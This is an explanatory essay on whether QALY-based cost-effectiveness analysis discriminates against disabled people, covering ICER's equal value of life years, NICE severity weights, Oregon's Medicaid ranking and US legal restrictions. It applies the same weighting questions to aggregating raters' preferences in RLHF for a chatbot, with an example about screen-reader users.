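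The calculation for the two women assumes that 0.6 measures how much the first woman has to gain from staying alive. The philosopher Frances Kamm, whose argument Nielsen discusses, gives a reason to doubt this. Someone whose life has a weight of 0.5 might reasonably risk death for a chance of full health. But if no cure exists, she might spend as much money and endure as much pain to stay alive as a healthy person would. Her answer in a standard gamble may therefore be a good guide to the value of curing her but not to the value of saving her life.

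Avoiding discrimination has a price too. Beckstead and Ord, in *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, imagine two 20-year-olds with a fatal disease, only one of whom can have treatment:

| Option | Who survives | Years | Health | QALYs, if blindness has a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Alice | 45 | Blind | 22.5 |
| Y | Beth | 60 | Blind | 30 |
| Z | Beth | 35 | Full health | 35 |

Y seems better than X, because Beth would gain more years than Alice in the same state. Z seems better than Y, because Beth herself prefers it. But if only X and Z are available, choosing Z means saving the person with fewer years to gain because she would be able to see. Someone who refuses to do that has circular preferences, since they prefer Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z. This can lead to absurd results. Suppose a doctor with these preferences is about to give Beth treatment Z when the vial for Y, which nobody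 was going to use, breaks. Only X and Z are now available, so he has to treat Alice instead.

Beckstead and Ord show that a lottery leads to a similar problem. They conclude that any rule for such choices has at least one unwelcome result, and that it is far from clear that health services should stop maximising QALYs. But their proof doesn't establish which result is worst, so someone who thinks discrimination is more serious than an occasional inconsistency can accept every step.

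### The National Council on Disability's case

The National Council on Disability made Harris's argument with its own example. Connie and Bill both use wheelchairs, have a quality weight of 0.5 and will die in four years without treatment. Connie's drug would give her 20 years in the same state, while Bill's would give him 20 years in full health. Connie gains 10 − 2 = 8 QALYs and Bill gains 20 − 2 = 18, so a payer who can afford only one drug will choose Bill's.

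Bill's drug does more, because it cures him. But over the four years he would have lived anyway, the cure adds only 4 × 0.5 = 2 QALYs. The other 8 QALYs of difference arise because each of the 16 extra years that both patients gain counts as 1 QALY for Bill and 0.5 for Connie. The Council argues that, over many such decisions, people whose conditions doctors can manage but not cure will have less access to treatment.

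The Council also doubts that Connie's weight should be 0.5. Such weights rely on ratings by the public, which tends to rate disabled lives lower than disabled people do. The usual questionnaire also has a question about walking, and someone who gets around easily in a wheelchair has to report the same problem as someone who can't get around at all. Ramps, special education and accommodating employers can matter more than the impairment does, but the questionnaire doesn't cover them. Because being unable to walk is a central feature of paraplegia, a low weight for that state is in practice a low weight for people with paraplegia.

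The argument is strongest for the lowest weights. If a state has a weight of 0, keeping someone alive in it adds no QALYs, so even the cheapest life-saving drug is poor value. If the weight is below 0, extending a life counts as a loss of health, as Schneider (2021) points out in *The QALY is ableist*. Keeping a person alive for a year in the worst state in Britain's new value set would lower the total by 0.567 QALYs, even if she considers her life well worth living.

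Defenders reply that health agencies use QALYs to choose treatments, not patients. The bioethicist Greg Bognar, whom the Council cites, argues that once a payer covers a drug, everybody who needs it can have it, disabled or not. This is a good answer for common illnesses. A health service that pays for a heart drug gives it to wheelchair users on the same terms as other patients, and it could only do otherwise by analysing wheelchair users separately. *QALYs and ambulatory status* notes that NICE knows the danger of such analyses and is unlikely to restrict a treatment to people who can walk.

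But some conditions disable nearly everyone who has them, so rejecting a treatment for one of these conditions has the same effect as rejecting the patients. The disability rights advocate Ari Ne'eman told the Council that Bognar's reply is like pointing out that people without cystic fibrosis can't get cystic fibrosis drugs either.

ICER agreed that nobody should use cost-effectiveness analysis to discriminate, but accused the Council of misrepresenting health economics and its history. It also argued that discarding measures of quality of life would mean ignoring what patients report about their own lives. This is a fair point about treatments for pain or fatigue, which would look worthless if analysts counted only years of life. But it doesn't resolve the complaint about Connie's case, because her drug doesn't change her quality of life.

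### Eleven analyses and one muscle disease

In *Do Quality-Adjusted-Life-Year-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses Discriminate Against Disabled Patients?*, Ma, Neumann and colleagues (2026) checked how often QALYs put disabled patients at a disadvantage. They first worked through five scenarios in which treatment changed disabled and non-disabled patients' survival or quality of life by different amounts. They found no systematic bias, since which group gained more depended on the size of those changes.

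They then searched Tufts University's registry of cost-effectiveness analyses for published examples on rheumatoid arthritis, type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. The results favoured the disabled subgroup in nine of the 11 analyses they found. This could mean that the subgroup gained more QALYs, that each QALY cost less, or that the treatment both improved health and saved money.

That is good evidence against the claim that QALYs always work against disabled people, but weaker evidence about how often they do. It comes from only 11 analyses of three diseases, all of which doctors can often relieve or slow. The analyses are also unusual in reporting results for a disabled subgroup. The National Council on Disability cites a review of 200 analyses in which only 19% reported any differences between groups of patients, and most of those looked only at age. An analysis without subgroups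 would not show when a drug that fails on average is the only one that works for some disabled patients.

Sedita and colleagues studied a much less favourable case, Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Children with this inherited disease gradually lose the use of their muscles and die young. The researchers used a model from ICER's assessment, in which the quality weight is 0.73 early in the disease and 0.64 shortly before patients stop walking. It then drops to 0.21, and to 0.18 in the last stage.

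In one hypothetical example, a treatment halts the disease for ten years and delays death by the same period. Five-year-olds who could still walk gained 4.62 QALYs from it, while thirteen-year-olds who could no longer walk gained 1.32. Yet the older group gained more life after discounting, about 6.1 years compared with 4.9 for the younger children, whose extra years lay further in the future.

The model implies that the treatment isn't worth providing to the older group, even if the manufacturer charges nothing for it. At $100,000 per QALY, their gain is worth $132,000, but living longer adds about $193,000 to their medical bills. A treatment that only postponed death in the last stage had a negative price for both groups at every threshold the researchers tried, up to $200,000 per QALY.

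Low quality weights only partly explain why the treatment that just postponed death had a negative price. At $50,000 per QALY, its price was still negative when the researchers valued each extra year at the American average of 0.851. Some of the problem therefore comes from charging a life-saving drug for all the care that the patients it saves later need, which would happen with any measure of health.

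*Discriminatory Properties of the Quality-Adjusted Life Year Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (2024), an earlier study by the same five researchers, found similar results. At a threshold of $150,000 per QALY or more, the highest price at which a treatment would be cost-effective was 98% lower for patients who had stopped walking. At $100,000 or less, no treatment, even one that stopped the disease permanently, was cost-effective for them at any price.

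Sarepta Therapeutics, which sells drugs for Duchenne, designed and paid for the 2026 analysis. It employed three of the five authors, and the other two had consulted for it. One of the three, Katherine Gooch, also co-wrote *QALYs and ambulatory status*. The company would benefit if insurers put a higher value on extending these patients' lives, and the researchers chose a disease with unusually low weights and treatments that they concede may be unrealistic. But the weights came from ICER, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

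The two sets of findings are compatible. In most of the real analyses that Ma and colleagues examined, disabled patients had enough to gain from better health to come out ahead. The Duchenne studies look only at the extra years of life, where a lower weight always means fewer QALYs for the same number of years. Nielsen similarly argues that cost-effectiveness analysis as agencies use it often avoids discrimination, but that the principle of maximising health discriminates whenever disability lowers the measured benefit. QALYs therefore do not disadvantage disabled people in general, but the method does tend to disadvantage them when a treatment extends life.

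### Weights that never mention disability

If the chatbot's developer weights people by the size of their loss, that is like valuing an improvement in quality of life. A screen-reader user then counts 30 times as much as a sighted user on questions about layout, however good or bad the rest of her life is.

Her quality of life would matter if the developer used QALYs to count deaths. Suppose the chatbot has 100 million users, 5 million of whom are blind and use screen readers, and it often answers questions about medicines. Screen readers garble tables, which gives each blind user an extra 30-in-a-million chance of a fatal overdose, so choosing tables would cause 150 deaths. Plain text gives each of the 95 million sighted users an extra one-in-a-million chance of a fatal overdose, so choosing it would cause 95 deaths. Everyone who dies would otherwise have lived another ten years.

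Beckstead and Ord say that analysts commonly give blindness a weight of 0.5. If the developer uses that figure, and 0.851 for sighted users, the totals are:

| Format | Deaths | Years of life lost | QALYs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 150 blind users | 1,500 | 1,500 × 0.5 = 750 |
| Plain text | 95 sighted users | 950 | 950 × 0.851 ≈ 808 |

Tables would cause 55 more deaths than plain text, but the developer would choose them because fewer QALYs would be lost. This result depends on the published weight for blindness, and with a weight above about 0.54 the developer would choose plain text. The developer could avoid the problem by giving every lost year the same value, as some health economists propose. The problem mostly disappears for harms that people recover from, because if a week of dizziness lowers everyone's weight by 0.2, a blind user loses as many QALYs as a sighted one.

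Capacity to benefit can also mislead a developer when inaccessible websites limit how much a chatbot helps disabled users. Suppose a trial measures how often people manage to order a repeat prescription online. With the chatbot's help, sighted users' success rate rises from 50% to 80%, but screen-reader users' rate rises only from 20% to 30% because many pharmacy websites don't work with their software. If the developer weights each person's comparisons by how much the chatbot helps her, a screen-reader user's comparisons count a third as much as a sighted user's. If 5% of users rely on screen readers, they then have only 1.7% of the influence on the model.

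Williams's principle doesn't require this. A decision about layout should depend on how much each person gains or loses from the layout, and screen-reader users have by far the most at stake. The developer mistakenly uses their benefit from the chatbot as a whole to measure their stake in the layout.

The low figure may also have little to do with blindness itself. Lundberg, in *Disability and Health State Utility Values*, objects that quality weights don't separate the effects of an impairment from those of physical and social barriers. In the trial, the barrier is the pharmacies' websites. A developer who turns the result into a weight also gives less weight in training to users who already face that barrier, which is close to Harris's double jeopardy. Their weight could also fall with each round, because a model trained mainly on sighted users' preferences will probably help screen-reader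 users less in the next trial.

Neither rule mentions disability. Harris warned that the same could happen with race and sex, if members of one group tend to recover less well from an operation or to have conditions that are expensive to treat. Philosophers call this indirect discrimination. On the definition Nielsen adopts, a policy indirectly discriminates against a group if it doesn't single the group out but disadvantages its members out of proportion to the benefits for others.

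A developer can test a set of weights against that definition by comparing the unweighted effects on each group. In the overdose example, choosing tables leads to 150 deaths among blind users and prevents 95 among sighted users, so it fails the test. In the original example, choosing plain text causes a total loss of 0.95 for sighted users and prevents a loss of 1.50 for screen-reader users, so it passes. But the developer has to know which users are disabled to run the test, even if the weights never use that information.

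## Attempts to correct the weights: equal life years, severity weights and guaranteed minimums

Health economists have tried several ways of changing how much a year of health counts, either to reflect what they thought society valued or to answer criticism that the measure was unfair. AI researchers have proposed similar rules for combining raters' preferences. They have also proposed a method that guarantees everyone a minimum instead of setting weights in advance.

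### Age weights in the early DALY

The first DALYs counted a year of health lost in young adulthood for more than one lost in childhood or old age. At age x, a year had the weight

$$a(x) = 0.1658\,x\,e^{-0.04x}$$

The age weight is 0 at birth, rises above 1 at about age 8, peaks at 1.52 at 25, drops below 1 again at about 55 and is 0.62 at 75. A year with a disability weight of 0.4 therefore counted as 0.61 DALYs for a 25-year-old and 0.25 for a 75-year-old. A child's death still counted heavily, because the years she lost included her twenties. According to *Calculating disability-adjusted-life-years lost (DALYs) in discrete-time*, researchers chose the constant 0.1658 so that the age weights would not change the world's total DALYs for 1990.

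*Quantifying the burden of disease* (Murray, 1994) explained that the age-weighting curve reflects the dependence of the young and the elderly on adults. When a parent falls ill, her children suffer too. But that is a reason to count the children's loss, and age is a poor proxy for it. A 25-year-old with no dependants got the full weight of 1.52, while a 75-year-old bringing up three grandchildren got 0.62.

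A better defence of age weights is that anyone who lives to old age has each of them in turn. As the WHO's page *Disability weights, discounting and age weighting of DALYs* points out, this isn't true of weights for race or income, which the global studies exclude. It also isn't true of a quality weight for a lifelong condition.

Many researchers were not persuaded by the case for age weighting. Anand and Hanson's critique, *Disability-Adjusted Life Years*, called its implications unacceptable. They also objected that the DALY's supporters had confused measuring how much disease there is with deciding whom to treat. *Systematic review of general burden of disease studies using disability-adjusted life years* lists further complaints, including that the weights had no empirical foundation and didn't match what societies value. Some national teams refused to use them. *Burden of disease in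 Thailand* left them out because its researchers thought that children and older people should not count for less than adults, and *Assessing the disease burden of Yi people by years of life lost* did so because China traditionally values the years of childhood and old age.

The 2010 global study dropped age weights, with the stated aim of making DALYs easier to calculate and interpret. Few researchers now use them. *Burden of infectious disease studies in Europe and the United Kingdom* found that 77% of the studies it reviewed applied neither age weights nor discounting.

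### Counting every added year the same

ICER developed the equal value of life years (evLY) in response to the charge that QALYs undervalue disabled people's survival. The change is small. For the t years a patient would have lived anyway, ICER still counts the improvement in her quality weight from $q_0$ to $q_1$. It then counts each of the e years that the treatment adds at 0.851, the American average, whatever her own health:

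$$\text{evLYs gained} = t\,(q_1 - q_0) + 0.851\,e$$

The two women who gained 6 and 8.51 QALYs from ten more years of life now gain 8.51 each. In the National Council on Disability's example, Connie's gain rises from 8 to 13.6 and Bill's falls from 18 to 15.6. Bill's remaining advantage of 2 comes from being cured in the first four years.

The drawback is that the measure ignores how good the added years are. Suppose two drugs each give a dying patient ten more years, but one leaves her quality of life at 0.4 because of side effects and the other leaves it at 0.8. The first drug gains 4 QALYs and the second gains 8. Patients would presumably much prefer the second, but both gain 8.51 evLYs.

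The total can also depend on whether ICER assesses drugs one after the other or together. Suppose a first drug adds ten years at a quality of life of 0.4, and a second drug, taken with it, raises the quality of those years to 0.8. If ICER assessed the drugs in turn, it would credit the first with 8.51 evLYs and the second with 4, for a total of 12.51, because by the second assessment the patient would have lived those years anyway. If a company sold both drugs as one pill, the gain would be only 8.51 evLYs, while the QALY gain would be 8 in both cases.

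ICER reports both measures, so readers can see where they differ. The two measures give the same result for a treatment that doesn't extend life, such as one that restores sight.

### Extra weight for severe illness

NICE takes a different approach. It multiplies the QALYs from a treatment by 1.2 or 1.7 if patients are badly enough off without it. To decide this, it compares their prospects with those of the general population of the same age and sex:

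$$\text{absolute shortfall} = Q_{\text{population}} - Q_{\text{patients}}$$

$$\text{proportional shortfall} = \frac{Q_{\text{population}} - Q_{\text{patients}}}{Q_{\text{population}}}$$

Each Q is the number of discounted QALYs that people can still expect, which for patients means under current care. NICE applies the higher of the two weights for which a condition qualifies:

| Weight | Absolute shortfall (QALYs) | Proportional shortfall |
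|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 12 | Below 85% |
| 1.2 | 12 to just under 18 | 85% to just under 95% |
| 1.7 | 18 or more | 95% or more |

Suppose a patient can expect 2 QALYs and people her age can expect 15. Her shortfall is 13 QALYs, or 87%, so a drug that gains her 1 QALY counts as gaining 1.2.

The two tests favour different patients. A child who can expect 10 QALYs instead of 24 has lost only 58%, but qualifies for the 1.2 weight because the absolute loss is 14. An 80-year-old whose healthy contemporaries can expect 5 QALYs cannot lose 12, but she qualifies for the 1.2 weight if she can expect only half a QALY, a loss of 90%.

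The weight jumps sharply at the thresholds. If the general population can expect 15 QALYs, patients who can expect 0.76 get a weight of 1.2 and patients who can expect 0.74 get 1.7. Other patients also lose health, because a health service that pays 1.7 times its usual price for a QALY could have bought 1.7 QALYs elsewhere with the same money.

The modifier also does little to address the complaint that QALYs undervalue disabled people's survival. If both women in the earlier example would die now without the drug, each has a proportional shortfall of 100% and gets a weight of 1.7. This raises their gains to 10.2 and 14.5 and widens the gap.

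Because the shortfalls depend on quality weights, a new value set could change who qualifies for extra weight. *What is the impact of EQ-5D-5L vs 3L on NICE Severity Weights?* (Wailoo, Biz and Hernández Alava, 2026) estimated the effect of Britain's new value set on 39 past decisions, the same ones used in the study of how it changes QALY gains. With the old values, 23 decisions had no extra weight, 12 had a weight of 1.2 and four had 1.7. With the new values, one decision moved from 1.7 to 1.2, and the average weight fell from 1.133 to 1.121.

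Proportional shortfall fell in 38 of the 39 decisions, because the new values rate many states of poor health as milder and patients therefore appear to have lost a smaller share of their health. But the average fell only from 59% to 55%, and the severity bands are wide. Wailoo and colleagues also looked at 18 decisions that already qualified for extra weight or came close, where a change seemed most likely, and again only one moved from 1.7 to 1.2. The choice of value set therefore affects the severity weight much less than it affects the QALY gain itself.

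A more gradual approach starts from people's attitudes to risks to their own health. Turner and colleagues describe the Generalized Risk-Adjusted Cost-Effectiveness framework, in which the value of a gain can depend on how ill the patient was and how uncertain the outcome is. If people valued health by its square root, for instance, an improvement from 0.2 to 0.3 would be worth almost twice as much as one from 0.8 to 0.9. This approach avoids thresholds, but someone has to choose the curve that relates health to value.

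### Weights for social disadvantage

NICE's severity weight depends on patients' illness and not on whether they are rich or poor. Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis adds that information. Analysts work out which social groups gain health from a programme and which lose it because the money is no longer available for other care. They can then give more weight to gains in groups with worse lifetime health. One common formula is

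$$\text{weight of group } g = \left(\frac{\bar{h}}{h_g}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

Here $h_g$ is the group's quality-adjusted life expectancy, $\bar{h}$ is the population average, and ε measures how much society dislikes inequality in health. If ε is 0, every QALY counts the same.

Suppose the richest fifth of a population can expect 75 QALYs over their lives and the poorest fifth 60. Two screening programmes cost the same, but the first would gain 100 QALYs for the richest fifth and the second would gain 70 for the poorest. With an ε of 1, a QALY for the poorest fifth counts 1.25 times as much as one for the richest, so the 70 QALYs count as 87.5 and the first programme is better. With an ε of 3, it counts 1.95 times as much, so the 70 QALYs count as 137 and the second programme is better. The ranking changes at an ε of about 1.6.

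The choice depends on a number that could not be measured in a trial of either programme. Surveys can ask people how much total health they would give up for a more equal distribution, but their answers are still ethical views. The weight also applies to the whole group, so a chronically ill person in the richest fifth counts for less than a healthy person in the poorest fifth.

Severity weights and weights for disadvantage are person weights that openly favour people who are worse off. This makes them easier to defend than weights that arise by accident from recruiting raters, but their users still have to decide who counts as worse off and how much extra weight those people should get.

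### From the average to the worst-off person

AI researchers face the same choice about how far to favour the worst-off. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, estimate a separate score for each rater and then combine the scores with a formula that has one adjustable number, α:

$$A_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

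Here $r_i$ is the score that person i gives an answer. As α approaches 0, the result approaches the ordinary average. As α becomes more negative, low scores count for more, and in the limit only the lowest one counts. Positive values favour the people who are already best off, which few people would want.

Adding up gains and losses already favours plain text in the chatbot example, so the example needs a small change to show the difference. If each of the five screen-reader users loses only 0.15 from tables instead of 0.30, while each of the 95 sighted users still gains 0.01, tables have the higher total, by 0.95 to 0.75. Like ε in the health formula, α sets how much extra weight the worse-off get, and plain text becomes the better choice once α falls below about −2.9. At an α of −3, a small improvement for a screen-reader user who gets tables counts about 1.6 times as much as the same improvement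 for a sighted user.

MaxMin-RLHF goes to the limit. It sorts raters into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each group and trains the language model to raise the lowest group's average score:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r_g(y)\right]$$

Here π is the language model's behaviour and $r_g$ is the score from group g's reward model. This rule is appealing because it doesn't let a high average hide a small group's low score. But it can give up very large gains to avoid small losses. If a change gave each of 95 people 0.5 but took 0.01 from each of the five worst-off, the rule would reject a total gain of 47.5 to avoid a total loss of 0.05.

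It is harder to find out who is worst off. Raters' comparisons show only the differences between scores, so developers have to choose where to put 0 on each person's scale. In the altered example, this choice changes the result even though nobody's preferences change. If plain text counts as 0 for everyone, tables put the screen-reader users at −0.15, and the rule selects plain text every time. If a random choice between the two formats counts as 0 instead, always using plain text puts each sighted user at −0.005 and makes them the worst off. The rule then selects each format half the time, which puts everyone at 0.

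The formula that Park and colleagues use gives the same choice if everyone's scores rise by the same amount, but the choice can change if one person's scores rise more than another's. To link the formula to a second method, based on probabilities, they assume that all raters' scores have the same lower bound. This assumption is a convention for comparing people, much like setting the value of being dead at 0 for everyone.

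Rules that favour the lowest score also reward exaggeration. In an example from Park and colleagues, raters state how strongly they favour each of two answers. The rule takes the lowest support for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100%. One rater favours the first answer at 60% and everyone else favours it at 20%. If all are honest, the first answer ends up with 33%. If the lone rater claims 87% instead, it ends up with 60%, exactly what she wanted, however many other raters there are. Park and colleagues propose charging raters for the effect of their ratings on everyone else, through a tax or lower pay. That might work with paid raters, but it is hard to imagine charging disabled users for reporting that a chatbot doesn't work for them.

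### Weights that follow from a guaranteed minimum

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest a compromise between maximising the total and caring only about the worst-off. The developer still looks for the largest weighted sum of benefits, but considers only models that leave each person n at or above a floor, $b_n$:

$$\max \sum_{n} w_n u_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_n \ge b_n \ \text{for every } n$$

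The standard way to solve such a problem is to reward the model for each unit of benefit above a person's floor and penalise it for each unit below, at a rate $\eta_n$ that is never negative. That turns the objective into

$$\sum_n w_n u_n + \sum_n \eta_n (u_n - b_n) = \sum_n (w_n + \eta_n)\,u_n - \sum_n \eta_n b_n$$

The last sum is the same whatever the model does, so only the first one matters. It is an ordinary weighted sum in which person n's weight has risen from $w_n$ to $w_n + \eta_n$. The increase $\eta_n$ is 0 if she ends up above her floor, and can be positive only if she ends up exactly on it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that suitable values of $\eta_n$ exist in their setting as long as at least one possible model respects every floor.

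They measure each person's benefit against a model that chooses between answers at random. In the altered example, with everyone's original weight set to 1, the results are:

| Rule | Share of answers with tables | Each sighted user | Each screen-reader user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 100% | +0.005 | −0.075 | +0.10 |
| Nobody loses more than 0.03 | 70% | +0.002 | −0.030 | +0.04 |
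| Nobody loses anything | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the model stops at 70%, so using more of either format must not raise the weighted sum. Moving entirely from plain text to tables raises the sighted users' total by 0.95 and lowers the screen-reader users' total by 0.75. These changes balance only if each screen-reader user has a weight of 0.95/0.75, or about 1.27, which makes η about 0.27. η is also the rate at which the total falls as a floor is tightened, so if the developer tightens all five floors by 0.01, the total falls by 5 × 0.27 × 0.01, or about 0.013.

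The 70% mixture comes from the floor. The developer could not have produced it by setting the weight to 1.27 directly, because the model always uses tables at 1.26 and never does at 1.28, and at exactly 0.95/0.75 every mixture is equally good.

Real models answer many kinds of question, and a floor applies to a person's average benefit across all of them. A screen-reader user could lose on layout and still be above her floor because she gains on other topics. As a developer raises a floor, the model's answers change first on the questions where the change least reduces other people's benefit, so each further increase of the same size reduces their benefit by at least as much as the one before.

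### How the floors performed on real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested guaranteed minimums on all four of their datasets and report the most detail for chatbot answers. On that dataset, ordinary RLHF, maximising total benefit and picking a rater at random each left some people worse off than a random choice between answers. With guaranteed minimums, nobody fell below the level the researchers set, but the average benefit declined as they raised it.

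Most of that loss came from a few people whose guaranteed minimums constrained the result. This would be desirable if those people had unusual needs, but the method protects any strong, unusual preference, including a taste for abusive answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe an opposite constraint, which limits how much everyone else may lose to accommodate one person.

A guaranteed minimum can differ from person to person. One option is to guarantee each person what she would get if the model followed a randomly chosen rater, and then look for improvements. Those improvements may be large, because the total from following a random rater fell short of the best possible total by 15.7% in the kidney data, 26.0% for chatbot answers, 31.0% for food donations and 41.8% for trolley problems.

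These tests use preferences estimated by a statistical model, which may not match people's real preferences. For chatbot answers, the researchers had about 57 comparisons per person and reduced every answer to 15 features. The estimated preferences correctly predicted 74.5% of choices that the model hadn't seen, compared with only 60.1% in the trolley data. The researchers also used two random halves of the data to estimate separately how much each person's participation helped or harmed every other person. For chatbot answers, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39. Some people may therefore appear to need a floor only because of errors in the estimates, while others who do need one may be missed.

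The guarantee also covers only people in the data. If no rater uses a screen reader, it doesn't protect people who do. The developer can set a minimum for a whole group, but first has to find out what its members need.

### Choosing weights or choosing protections

When NICE gives severe illness a weight of 1.7, it knows the most it will pay for a QALY but not which patients will get treatment, because some drugs will be too expensive even with the extra weight. A developer who sets a floor knows the worst outcome anyone in the data can get, at least according to the fitted preferences, but learns how much other people lose only after solving the optimization problem.

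Guaranteed minimums are easier to discuss in public than weights. Most people could form an opinion on whether a chatbot should be allowed to leave blind users unable to read one answer in ten, but few could say whether a blind user should have a weight of 1.27 or 1.7. If meeting a minimum turns out to be unreasonably burdensome, the developer can lower it.

Floors would be harder to use in a health service, because no budget could guarantee every patient a decent number of QALYs. The AI version avoids this problem when the floor is 0, because a model that chooses at random always meets it. But a floor of 0 is a weak guarantee if one of the answers is dangerous, since it allows a model to give a user the wrong dose half the time, as long as the user is no worse off than under random choice.

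Floors don't remove the need to compare people's stakes either. A rule that nobody may lose more than 0.03 assumes that 0.03 means the same for everyone. If the developer measured the screen-reader users' benefits on a scale a tenth as large, each of them would appear to lose only 0.0075 from always using tables. The floor would never take effect, and their weights would stay at 1. Users would also have a reason to exaggerate. If the screen-reader users claimed to lose 0.30 instead of 0.15, the floor would cut the share of tables from 70% to 60%.

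Wojtowicz and colleagues also test a floor that lets each person lose at most 5% of her maximum possible gain. This floor is the same whatever scale the developer uses for her, and in the example it would reduce tables to 52.5% of answers. But it protects someone with a trivial preference about fonts as strictly as someone who needs to read the dose on a prescription. A floor of 0 doesn't depend on the size of anyone's scale either, but the developer still has to add up different people's benefits to choose among the models that satisfy it.

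The comparison is easier when the harm has a natural unit, such as risk of death. In the overdose example, the developer could rule out any format that added more than 10 in a million to anyone's risk of dying. This would rule out tables, which add 30 in a million, and allow plain text, which adds one, whatever quality weight blindness was given. Someone would still have to justify the limit, but it would mean the same thing for both groups. Confusion from a garbled table and irritation at a long answer have no such unit, so a developer who wants to limit those harms first has to decide how much of one person's confusion equals another's irritation.

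## How QALYs fared in American and British politics

Health agencies have had to defend judgements of this kind to patients, legislators and courts. In Britain, NICE still uses the QALY to advise the National Health Service (NHS), and in August 2026 it adopted a new set of quality weights. In 1992 the US federal government rejected the most ambitious attempt to ration care with such weights, and federal law has since restricted their use three times.

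### Oregon's list

Medicaid pays for the health care of poor Americans and is funded jointly by the federal government and the states. Around 1990, Oregon's programme covered people with incomes up to 58% of the federal poverty line. The state wanted to cover everyone below the poverty line and to pay for it by covering fewer services. Officials would rank treatments for particular conditions by cost-effectiveness and fund them in that order until the money ran out.

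Few health plans have involved the public as much as this one. According to *Priority setting in health care*, a state commission held 11 public hearings and 47 town meetings and ran a telephone survey. It used what residents said to set quality weights for different states of health, then calculated each treatment's cost per quality-adjusted life year.

The first ranking put capping a tooth just above surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill. A cap cost about $40 and gained a third of a quality-adjusted year, while the operation cost about $4,000 and gained 34 quality-adjusted years, so both cost about $120 per year gained. The arithmetic was correct, since the price of one operation would buy 100 caps, which together gained about as many years. But hardly anyone thinks 100 capped teeth make up for a woman's death. After a public outcry, the commission abandoned the method and ranked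 treatments largely by judgement.

Oregon still needed federal permission to change its Medicaid programme, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) refused in August 1992. The health secretary sent the state an analysis under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a civil rights law passed two years earlier. It found considerable evidence that Oregon's list was based in large part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than another person's (Sullivan, 1992). Because the analysis covered how Oregon had compiled the list, dropping the cost-effectiveness formula was not enough to win approval.

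Sullivan urged Oregon to try again. The state took the survey's quality-of-life ratings out of the ranking, and the federal government approved a revised plan in 1993. No court had ruled on whether HHS had read the law correctly. *The "Oregon Plan" and the ADA*, a law review article from the time, proposed a balancing test for judges who might have to decide that question.

### What Congress restricted

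The Affordable Care Act of 2010 set up an institute to fund research comparing treatments, but barred it from using a cost per QALY, or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, as a threshold for what care is cost-effective or recommended. The act also barred the health secretary from using such a threshold to decide what Medicare, the federal programme for older and some disabled people, covers or pays. A joint letter from patient groups, published by the Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America (AAFA, 2023), quotes the clause.

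The clause bars Medicare from using cost per QALY as a threshold for coverage. Officials can read a study that puts a drug at $180,000 per QALY, but they can't set a rule against paying for anything above $150,000. The clause doesn't mention private insurers or Medicaid.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 required Medicare to negotiate the prices of some drugs, but barred it from using evidence that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as worth less than extending the life of someone who is none of these. Officials could presumably still consider a finding that a drug relieves pain, but not one that counts ten extra years of a disabled patient's life as only six QALYs.

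The Act's requirements on age are less clear. An official who preferred a younger patient because she had more years to gain might be treating an older patient's life as worth less, or might only be counting the years each patient would gain.

The National Council on Disability wanted to go further and called for a moratorium on using QALYs in Medicare and Medicaid decisions, according to *Moving to Personalized Medicine Requires Personalized Health Plans*. A later brief from the council described possible replacements. Some were modified QALYs, and others avoided the QALY altogether, for example by scoring a treatment separately on several criteria.

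In February 2024 the House of Representatives voted 211 to 208 for a bill to extend the ban to other federal health programmes, including Medicaid. The Senate never voted on the bill, and supporters reintroduced it in June 2025.

### The 2024 rule

HHS meanwhile used a much older law, Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which forbids disability discrimination by anyone who receives federal money, including most hospitals and every state Medicaid agency. In May 2024, HHS's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024) added a provision on value assessment, 45 CFR 84.57. Under this provision, recipients may not deny people a service, or give them an unequal chance of getting it, by using any measure that discounts the value of extending life on the basis of disability.

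The three restrictions differ in whom they bind and what they cover:

| Law | Who has to obey it | What it forbids | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act, 2010 | The research institute, and HHS when it runs Medicare | Thresholds based on cost per QALY | Calculating and publishing QALYs |
| Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | Officials negotiating Medicare drug prices | Counting longer life for less if the patient is elderly, disabled or terminally ill | Evidence about quality of life |
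| 45 CFR 84.57, 2024 | Organisations that receive money from HHS | Discounting longer life because of disability when deciding on services | Measures of better quality of life, and academic research |

None of them bans the QALY itself. The two later laws are aimed only at how it counts the years that a treatment adds.

Many commenters on the draft rule asked HHS to protect quality of life in the same way. HHS declined because measuring how much a treatment improves patients' lives often helps disabled people. A drug that relieves a disabling symptom can sell for a higher price if the payer counts the relief. But a measure that undervalues disabled people's survival breaks the rule even if it values quality of life generously enough to make up the whole difference.

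HHS also rejected the argument that a QALY is "only one step" in a decision that includes other factors. It refused to ban every method that divides cost by a general unit of health, because a ban would have ruled out alternatives that don't discriminate. It took no position on whether quality weights should come from patients or the public.

Researchers may still use QALYs, but a payer cannot avoid the rule by citing their work. HHS gives the example of a state Medicaid agency that reads a study with several possible prices for a drug, each calculated by a different method. For the woman with the spinal condition, such a study might give a price of $600,000 using QALYs and $851,000 using ICER's equal-value life years. The agency could use the $851,000 price when negotiating with the manufacturer, but using the $600,000 price could break the rule.

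The provision has since survived a lawsuit that could have removed it. Texas and 16 other states sued over the rule in September 2024. By 2026 the remaining states still asked the court to strike down the whole rule, but they mainly objected to its requirement to serve disabled people in the community where appropriate instead of in institutions. HHS first defended the rule, then changed sides after the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the law did not require this.

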